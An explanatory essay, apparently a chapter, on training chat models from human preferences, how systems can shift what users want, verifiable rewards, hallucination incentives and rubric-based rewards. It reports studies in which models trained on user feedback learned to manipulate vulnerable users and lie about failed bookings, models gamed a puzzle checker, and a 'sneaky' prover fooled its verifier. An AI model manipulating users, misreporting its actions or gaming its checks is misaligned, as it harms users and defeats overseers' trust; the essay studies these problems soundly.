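People also stop wanting things they can't have. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book on this *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so on a preferentist view he loses nothing by going without them. Elster thought that wants that shrink this way, without the person intending it, are a poor basis for judging how well off people are. He contrasted them with wants that people change deliberately, as when someone with a bad knee gives up running and sets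 out to enjoy swimming.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave a more serious example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about their conditions until a government programme prompted them to question them. She concluded that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, such as being able to live in good health, whether or not people ask for them. People could still choose not to use them.

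Chat models provide a milder example. Voters on Chatbot Arena became harder to please as models improved, which suggests that satisfaction depends partly on what people have come to expect. If every model handles a user's language badly, she might rate a clumsy answer highly because she has never seen a better one.

Choices can also conflict with what the same person thinks at another time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people often plan to wait for a larger, later reward when both options are far off, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. Tom might likewise be someone who resolves every Sunday to write his own Spanish emails but asks for a translation every Monday. A model trained on Monday's choices will give Tom translations he later wishes he hadn't chosen. But regret doesn't prove a choice was wrong. People regret sensible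 investments that happen to lose money, and on Sunday Tom may forget how busy he is on Mondays.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman drew a more general conclusion in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant, including her duties and other people's interests, so satisfying it needn't make her better off. In his view, preferring something doesn't make it good for her, but her choices are good evidence of what is good for her, as long as she is choosing for her own benefit, knows the facts and judges them well.

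On Hausman's view, developers can rely on preference labels about which explanation is easier to follow, because readers are well placed to judge that, but should discount labels on medical claims that annotators couldn't check. They should also be careful about how hard they optimise for preference labels, because the labels are only evidence of help, and training a model to get favourable labels is different from training it to help.

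### The four theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against preferentism more broadly. They describe it as a cluster of four theses, and say that most work on AI alignment assumes at least two of them:

- People's behaviour is roughly what we'd expect if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a single numerical scale can represent those preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and developers should design AI systems to do the same.
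- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

They dispute the first thesis, arguing that people build preferences out of reasons and values. A traveller choosing a flight considers the price, the length of the journey and perhaps the emissions, then decides how much each matters this time. A system with access to her reasons might be able to predict what she would choose if she were travelling with a baby, but it couldn't predict this from her choice of the early flight alone.

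Their case against the second thesis starts from choices that people can't settle. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job near her parents and a job abroad. If she valued the two exactly equally, an extra £100 a year at the local job would settle the choice, but she might well still be undecided. In that case her ranking has a gap rather than a tie, and expected utility theory doesn't allow gaps.

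Defenders of the theory reply that gaps in her preferences let other people exploit her. She might swap the local job with the extra £100 for the job abroad, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swap the job abroad for the local job without the extra money, for the same reason. She would end up £100 a year worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite recent work showing that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. If that is right, the gaps aren't irrational, and a system that filled them in would be imposing a ranking she doesn't have.

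A theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955 supports the fourth thesis. Suppose that every person and the system all follow expected utility theory and share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the system must be maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is the weight it receives. The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because that is what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people affected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real people's preferences have gaps, that comparing one person's gains with another's requires a moral judgement, and that no company has an incentive to build a system that serves everyone equally.

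### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the third and fourth theses. They want developers to align each system with standards suited to its role, and the people it affects to negotiate those standards. Under this proposal, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a chat model should act as a good assistant would. They accept that satisfying preferences is a reasonable goal for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another.

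A good assistant, as they describe it, doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that what she wanted in one situation carries over to the next. It recognises that her values may matter more than her immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating her. It also takes other people into account, so it might refuse to help the man humiliate his former girlfriend, or try to talk him out of it. If Tom asked it to translate the email, it might offer to go through it with him, but it would simply translate it if he said he had to send it in ten minutes.

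Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do some of this without describing it that way, since annotators judge answers by standards such as helpfulness. The training method could therefore stay much the same, but the proposal would change what developers ask annotators and when developers should overrule them. For example, even if most people would enjoy copyrighted stories, that wouldn't settle whether a model should write them, because copyright holders might have a veto.

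The proposal is weakest where people disagree about what a good assistant would do. For these cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use the standards people would agree on if they negotiated. But nobody can observe a hypothetical agreement, just as nobody can observe Harsanyi's true preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are probably right that people can agree on a few standards more easily than on a ranking of every outcome, although "be helpful" is easy to agree on partly because it leaves so much undecided.

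### The case for deferring to people

A preferentist could accept most of these examples and still think the alternatives are worse. If a system doesn't go by what people choose, someone else has to decide when their choices are mistaken, and that person can be wrong too. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of doctors said they preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey published in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. The earlier doctors presumably meant well, but they were deciding for patients who could have decided for themselves. An AI company that overrode its users' preferences would be deciding for far more people, and might confuse what is good for them with what is good for its business.

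Preferentists can also argue that their critics have no neutral judge to appeal to. Someone has to set the standards for a good assistant, and if the people affected negotiate them, the standards will still depend on those people's preferences. This is a fair point, but preferentism isn't neutral either. A developer who trains on preferences has to decide whose preferences count, what to ask, and whether Tom's choice on Monday matters more than his resolution on Sunday. Both sides have to make value judgements, so the need for them doesn't favour either.

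The best argument for deferring to people may be that they have authority over their own lives, even when they choose badly. John Stuart Mill defended a version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). A woman can be entitled to leave a secure job for a start-up even if doing so will make her worse off. The argument doesn't assume that satisfying people's preferences is good for them, so objections to that claim don't refute it.

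But the argument from authority is a better reason to let users instruct a model and change its settings than to train the model on whatever earns approval. The woman has authority over her own life, whereas an annotator usually judges answers for somebody else, and a reward model pools the judgements of many annotators. Respecting a choice also differs from optimising to win it. A waiter respects a customer's choice by bringing the dessert she ordered. A restaurant that tests hundreds of menus to find the one that sells the most dessert may also satisfy her preference, but it does more than respect her choice.

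### A system that can change what people want

The restaurant could go further and give its customers a taste for dessert. A system that can change the preferences that determine its score can score well either by satisfying those preferences or by changing them to match what it does.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob rates the first one at −100 and, after his conversion, each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, converting him breaks even after two steps and is 100 points ahead after three. A system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings will therefore convert him if it expects at least three steps.

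Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for simple cases where a person can have only two sets of preferences and can't change back. A system that plans far enough ahead will change her preferences if her long-run average rating would then be higher than the best it could achieve without the change. Her ratings may drop at first, but that loss matters less the longer the system has to benefit.

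They then compared eight ways to choose whose preferences should count when a person can change. Each has a serious flaw.

| Preferences that the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | It can pay to change her early and collect approval later, as with Bob |
| Those she has at the end | Anything that wins her over by then counts as success |
| Those she has at the start | She may be unable to change her mind, or may get what she once wanted and hate it |
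| Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Those she has at each moment, with a ban on influencing how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those she has right now, ignoring the future | Some influence works immediately, such as clickbait |
| One set that the developer considers correct | The developer has to decide which set is correct |
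| Every set she could come to have, acting only if none of them would make the system worse than doing nothing | Often, only doing nothing qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF for chat models resembles using people's final preferences, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. If the answer persuades them of something false, it scores higher as a result.

Banning all influence isn't a good solution either, because tutoring and therapy are meant to change people. A developer also can't tell good influence from bad by looking at the ratings. Bob's numbers would fit a child who hates her first piano lesson but loves playing for the rest of her life. Carroll and colleagues also show that the influence can seem desirable when the same mathematical structure is given a different story. People judge the two cases differently because of their views on conspiracy theories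 and piano lessons, which the ratings don't record.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when users' approval is its only reward. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

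Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, such as by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

In the conversations modelled on therapy, the researchers then made only some users responsive to harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice. A developer could easily miss this in a random sample of conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the trained models no worse than before.

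Two attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Mixing safety examples into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The users were simulated, so this is weak evidence about how often such behaviour would arise with real people. The vulnerable users also came with background text implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which gave the model a clearer signal than many real conversations would. Most of the experiments show a model exploiting wants that users already had. The user booking a ticket wanted one throughout, and the model lied about the booking. The closest test of influence on what users want was a setting where users were unsure whether to do something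 harmful, such as start smoking. These users gave higher ratings later if they went ahead and enjoyed it, and the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues describe this set-up as unrealistic.

Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should treat influence on preferences as part of the alignment problem instead of assuming that preferences stay fixed. They describe preferences as layered. Tom's layers might be his wish for a quick translation, his goal of passing an exam, his idea of himself as someone who keeps his resolutions, and the value he places on achievement. Kanwal and Tran would judge a system by how all of these develop over time, and in particular by whether the person endorses the changes on reflection, whether the changes rest on accurate beliefs, and whether they came about without manipulation.

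Reflective endorsement is a better test than immediate approval, but a system can influence it too. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it reminds her of her goal. She ends up happily eating fast food and approving of the assistant's influence, which would have horrified her at the start. Her approval would mean more if she gave it after learning how the assistant had changed her mind and seeing her latest medical results.

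### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. In January 2026, OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and users protested again. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI had already withdrawn the sycophantic April 2025 update, so the protesters were defending a different version of GPT-4o.

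The evidence for these users' preference was unusually strong. They stated it publicly, and some paid for a subscription and selected GPT-4o from a menu day after day, which is much better evidence than a single thumbs-up. They had also tried GPT-5, so they knew the alternative. That 0.1% can be several hundred thousand people at a company with hundreds of millions of users, but they would still lose a majority vote, however strongly they felt.

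It is harder to say whether the preference was informed. Some users relied on GPT-4o for writing or other work and could judge whether its replacement did the job. Others had become emotionally attached to it. Several lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged users' delusions or suicidal thoughts, and people in that state may struggle to judge how it affects them. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues also suggest that people tend to trust a model more when it takes their side, and may describe it as objective.

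Users' attachment to GPT-4o came partly from using it, so using the attachment to justify the model's behaviour would be circular. But people also come to love their friends by spending time with them, and we don't dismiss friendship for that reason. The relationship should be judged by its effect on the person. A study could follow willing users who kept GPT-4o and similar users who didn't, and compare their sleep, friendships and views of the model a few months later. A user who still valued the model after a month without it would have a stronger claim that it was good for her, though OpenAI might still have had other reasons to stop running it.

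### What people say they want

Developers could also ask people to describe the behaviour they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short instructions for an AI model that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for the PRISM project. Truthfulness was the most common request, mentioned by 49% of people. Most of the other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter.

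People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. They disagreed openly about how human a model should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if a user asks. People can't express that distinction by choosing between two answers.

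People's choices seem to differ from what they would ask for. The programmers who judged ChatGPT's answers said they cared about correctness but missed many errors. Search Arena's voters favoured answers with more citations even when the sources were irrelevant. Chatbot Arena's voters tended to prefer answers that agreed with users' mistaken moral claims, though few people would ask a model to agree with them when they're wrong.

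One explanation is that people say they want truth because it sounds good, and their picks show what they really want. Another is that they do want truth but can't recognise it in the time they have. The programmers fit the second explanation better, and the citation result could fit it too. The preference for agreement is harder to explain this way, at least where voters could tell that a claim was wrong.

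Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that well-funded models still make things up even though users clearly ask for accuracy, and that this suggests current methods fail to identify what people want. That doesn't follow, because developers may know that people want accurate answers and still not know how to produce them reliably.

What people say they want is also an imperfect guide. The answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant spent 13 minutes on a survey of about 20 questions, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as first thoughts. Their two human coders agreed only moderately about which values the answers expressed. The picks and the stated wants come from different people. PRISM recorded both participants' instructions and their ratings of chat models' answers, so researchers could test whether participants who asked for truthfulness rated accurate answers higher.

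### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published standards for their models that reject short-term approval as the goal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the company's assistant as a tool for empowering people, and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. To avoid paternalism, as many of its instructions as possible are defaults that users can override, even just through context. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing. Other rules apply whatever the user prefers, including OpenAI's commitment not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

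OpenAI also tells its models not to flatter users or always agree with them, and to support users' relationships with other people instead of encouraging emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should respond when a question rests on a false or unsupported premise.

In the new constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and that the company doesn't want Claude to do this. It wants people to return to Claude only because Claude adds something to their lives, as a trusted friend does. It accepts reliance on Claude that users would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should respond differently if she has said that she wants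 to improve her skills.

By that standard, Claude should consider Tom's wish to learn Spanish even when he asks for a translation. OpenAI's emphasis on autonomy points more towards giving him the translation and letting him ask for a lesson. The two approaches differ in emphasis, since OpenAI also wants its models to consider the intent behind a request, and Anthropic also warns against paternalism. In practice, Claude and OpenAI's models might both translate the email and offer to explain it.

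Reflective endorsement is close to Harsanyi's idea of true preferences and has the same practical problem, which is that a model has to predict from a conversation what the user would endorse after more thought. The prediction may be wrong, or a flattering prediction may earn a better rating than an accurate one. Writing a standard down doesn't ensure that training will produce a model that follows it either, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models didn't yet fully follow the Model Spec. To train a model on what users would endorse a month later, a developer needs a way to measure that, and a rating at the end of a conversation comes too early.

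## Can a check on correctness replace preference?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model using a program's check of its answers instead of people's preferences, has made models much better at mathematics and programming. But most requests to a chat model have no answer that a program can easily check. Existing checks also contain errors, and they usually don't measure whether the model was guessing or whether a reader could follow its reasoning.

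### One problem, eight attempts

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but six numbers, such as 15, are multiples of both. The answer is therefore 33 + 20 − 6, or 47.

The policy writes eight solutions. Two end in 47. Five end in 53, because they count the six shared numbers twice, and one ends in 41, because it leaves those numbers out. The verifier finds the final number in each solution and compares it with 47. The two solutions that match get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.

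The training algorithm then compares each solution with the rest of its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the formula for a popular algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

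Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight had been right or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, StepFun's developers therefore had their model attempt each problem 24 times and kept only those it solved sometimes but not always.

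The exponential formula shows how training on a correctness check differs from training on preferences. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training at optimisation strength β multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^β. A policy that was right 25% of the time would be right 87% of the time at β = 3. Confident wording doesn't affect this reward, so it can't lower accuracy as it did when annotators rewarded it.

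But the formula doesn't change the mix of right solutions. If one right solution in ten explained why we subtract 6, one in ten still would after training. The verifier also checks only the final number, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets the full reward. StepFun's developers tried to catch such cases by having a language model penalise right answers that rested on flawed reasoning, so the reward also depended on that model's judgement.

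### From Tülu 3 to most reasoning models

The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, a set of models and training methods that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. Its developers first trained the models on preference labels with DPO, then used RLVR for mathematics problems and for instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. It first trained an experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding the model for right answers and for putting its reasoning in a required format. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided using a reward model at this stage, partly because the model being trained can learn to exploit one.

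Gupta and Joshi report that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits it with driving these models' recent progress. How much of the improvement comes from the check is less clear. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it already favoured. Mittal and colleagues tested this by training small models to produce either right answers or whatever the original model had considered most probable. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 66.9% with the correctness reward and 63.5% at best with the other. The second method was also unstable, and the same model's score fell to 19.6% by the end of training. The correctness reward also did better on harder competition problems, with a different model.

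Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a higher score on an old test is weak evidence that a correctness reward taught the model anything.

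### Most requests have no answer key

People use chat models largely for writing, advice and information, and few of these requests come with an answer key. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) provide a rough measure in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4o to classify 500 questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o classified 75% of the questions as having more than one valid answer, and a similar share as missing details needed for a definite answer.

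A question can have several valid answers and still be checkable. A program can check any answer to a request for a prime number above 100, which has infinitely many valid answers, but it can't check an answer about combining two medicines, even though only one is right. The sample also contained only short English questions. It left out requests such as rewriting a letter of apology, which are even harder to check, so 75% may be too low an estimate of the share verifiers can't handle.

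Correctness still matters in many of these conversations. *WildClaims* (2025) extracted 121,905 factual claims from 3,000 WildChat conversations, or about 16 for each message analysed. Depending on the method, between 18% and 51% of the conversations contained factual claims that needed checking. If someone asks for a plan for a weekend in Lisbon, no program can mark the whole plan right or wrong, but the plan might give the wrong opening time for a museum. To catch such errors, a verifier would need a reliable source for every claim, and it could still pass a plan that was accurate but dull.

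Developers can create more tasks with checkable answers. *ReSyn* (2026), for example, trains models on synthetic problems that each come with a verifier. This gives a model more practice at reasoning, and some of what it learns may help it plan the weekend in Lisbon, but the plan itself still has no check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, concludes that RLVR complements training on preferences and doesn't replace it. It adds that even where a check exists, the reward usually captures only a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

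### When the check is wrong

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes verifiers in mathematics and code as exact, unlike those used for other tasks. They apply a fixed rule exactly, but the rule can give the wrong verdict. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four versions of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that equalled the key but were written differently. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected were correct.

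Tests of computer programs can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers use to compare models. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, so the rest of the set may have fewer flaws. But even if the rest had none, about 16% of the whole set would be affected. Gupta and Joshi describe a separate audit that looked for wrong solutions that passed the tests, and found them on 28.5% of the problems it sampled from the same set.

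Even a formal proof leaves room for error, because the program Lean can confirm that the proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the person who posed the problem intended.

How much a faulty check matters depends on whether the model can learn to exploit it. If a verifier's mistakes are random, the strength of the learning signal is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers it accepts) − (share of right answers it rejects)

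A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, the difference between the two rates, so we'd expect the model to learn about 70% as fast as it would with a perfect verifier. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, not far below the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Other models did less well, and one collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions.

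Consistent mistakes can do far more damage. In a set of arithmetic tasks, researchers made the verifier accept any answer containing a particular word. The trained model got only 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound verifier. Mistakes that annotators share have a similar effect on a reward model.

Models also find flaws in checkers that nobody planted. Helff and colleagues (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained models on puzzles that required working out a general rule from examples. The checker tested only whether the model's answer classified the examples correctly. Some models learned to list the examples with their classifications instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. From about step 250 of training, the models' ability to find rules lagged behind their rising reward. A stricter checker that rejected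 such lists almost eliminated the gap.

Repairs like this are the main advantage of a verifier over annotators. Once a developer knows about a bad test, she can rewrite it and mark every answer again, whereas annotators who share a misconception may keep it even if she changes their instructions. In one set of programming tasks, repairing the 18 worst groups of tests removed about half of the rewards for wrong code. But she has to notice the problem first, and she can't do that from the reward alone. In one run described in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. To detect this, a developer needs a measure of accuracy that she doesn't use for training.

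Most of these results come from a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Training with a perfect verifier can still teach a model to bluff. Suppose a user asks for a little-known chemist's birthday, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Even a random date would score higher on average than "I don't know."

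Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods confidently. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Their analysis suggests that some ignorance is unavoidable. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after learning to predict text. Marking can't supply the missing facts, but it can affect whether the model admits it lacks them.

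Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks because developers improve their models to do well on them. Most benchmarks mark answers this way. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
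| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give GPT-5-thinking-mini a score of −4 out of 100 and o4-mini a score of −51.

In general, if a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

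p − k × (1 − p)

With a penalty of 3, the guess about the chemist's birthday has an expected score of 0.3 − 3 × 0.7, or −1.8, so the model does better to say that it doesn't know. Guessing is better only if p is above k/(k + 1), or 75% here. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising models for admitting uncertainty. The *Nature* version of their work is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

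### Training models to say "I don't know"

The same scoring can serve as a training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than declining only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Across four tests of factual knowledge, they report 28.9% fewer false answers than with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

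Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state how confident it was. They used the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states 30%, and −0.27 if it claims 90%. Bluffing about its confidence therefore costs it reward, while a right answer still earns more than a wrong one. Damani and colleagues found that this made the stated confidence much more reliable without reducing accuracy. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made it less reliable.

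A penalty for errors can also make a model too cautious. With a penalty of 3, a model that is right 60% of the time on every question would average −0.6 points per answer, so it would do best never to answer. That might be sensible for questions about combining medicines, but it would make no sense in a pub quiz.

The developer therefore has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and a check on correctness can't settle that. It depends on how much the mistake would harm the person asking and how much risk she would accept if she understood it. Side-by-side votes aren't a good way to measure either, because Chatbot Arena's voters disliked answers that admitted a model's limits.

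### Right answers that are hard to follow

DeepSeek-R1-Zero got better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. Its verifier gave the same reward whether the working was in English, Chinese or both. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek began training with examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. It reported that the language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept the reward because people preferred the more readable result.

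Rewarding correctness can make solutions less readable even though the verifier ignores style. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are clear and half are messy, and 20% of the clear ones are right but 40% of the messy ones are. The messy ones might do better because they try several approaches. If training kept only the right solutions, two-thirds of them would be messy.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found a drawback of this kind on school mathematics problems. They trained models at OpenAI to reach right answers, then asked people with limited time to judge whether solutions were correct. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging solutions from heavily optimised models as when judging those from less optimised ones.

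To deal with this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then trained a larger model in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded for right solutions that the small model rated as likely to be right. In the "sneaky" role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the small model rated the same way, and these were used to train the small model to make fewer such mistakes. Over several rounds, people got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. Training for readable solutions improved the larger model's accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone.

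The time limit matters here, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments, and the problems were easy for current models. Still, Wen and colleagues found something similar when they trained for true correctness, since evaluators were often unsure about correct answers.

### Does approval measure what correctness leaves out?

A correct answer that nobody can follow is less useful than a clear one, and an annotator would probably prefer the clear one. So human approval partly measures readability, which a check on correctness omits. But it does so unreliably. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted more wrong programs after training had made the programs harder to read. A reader in a hurry may assume that a solution is right if it is too tangled to check.

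A better way to test clarity is to show people a mixture of right and wrong solutions and measure how often they judge them correctly within a few minutes. Clear writing should help readers accept the right solutions and reject the wrong ones, whereas persuasive writing would raise approval of them all. This test needs problems with known answers, so it works best in mathematics and programming, where RLVR is already strongest. In those fields, developers could reward both correctness and clarity without asking anyone which solution they prefer.

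Even then, some choices would remain. Kirsten and colleagues asked several leading models ten times each to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models gave only Euclid's classic proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. A verifier would give every answer full marks, even if the model were helping a student who had already struggled with Euclid's proof and wanted another approach. An annotator who saw only one of these answers might approve of it too, because the lack of variety is visible only across many answers. The student could ask for a different proof, but someone would still have to judge which of the others would suit her.

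In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic, but it still used reward models trained on preferences to score responses to general requests.

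## What can guide training where no check exists?

When no program can check an answer, developers can go beyond asking which answer people prefer by writing down what a good answer should contain, comparing each answer with one they already trust, or giving annotators better evidence. These methods still rely on someone's judgement of what makes an answer good, but that person may know more than someone casting a quick vote, and other people can often inspect the reasons for the judgement.

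### A rubric for a medical question

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a separate rubric for each question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, shortened here and shown with the weights the researchers gave each category.

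| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem at first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Notes that the results indicate severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
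| Doesn't give the full dose without mentioning the risk | Pitfall | 0.9 |

A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by 5.3, the total weight of all the criteria.

Suppose one answer calculates the 780 correctly, shows its working and recommends the whole dose with no warning. If it meets the first, fourth and fifth criteria, it earns 2.4 / 5.3, or 45%. Another answer recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the formula, the working and the patient's results. It earns 2.6 / 5.3, or 49%. A doctor would call the first answer dangerous and the second safe, yet their rewards hardly differ. Each criterion is sensible, but because the reward adds up their weights, points for clear working can offset a dangerous dose.

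GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics from reference answers, and the researchers chose the weights by hand. They got better results than with the fixed weights when they showed the grading model the whole rubric and asked for one overall score from 1 to 10, but this makes it harder to see why an answer scored well. Mistakes in the source can also carry over into a rubric. One of the science rubrics gives credit for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, repeating what looks like a misspelling of "emulsifiers" in the question.

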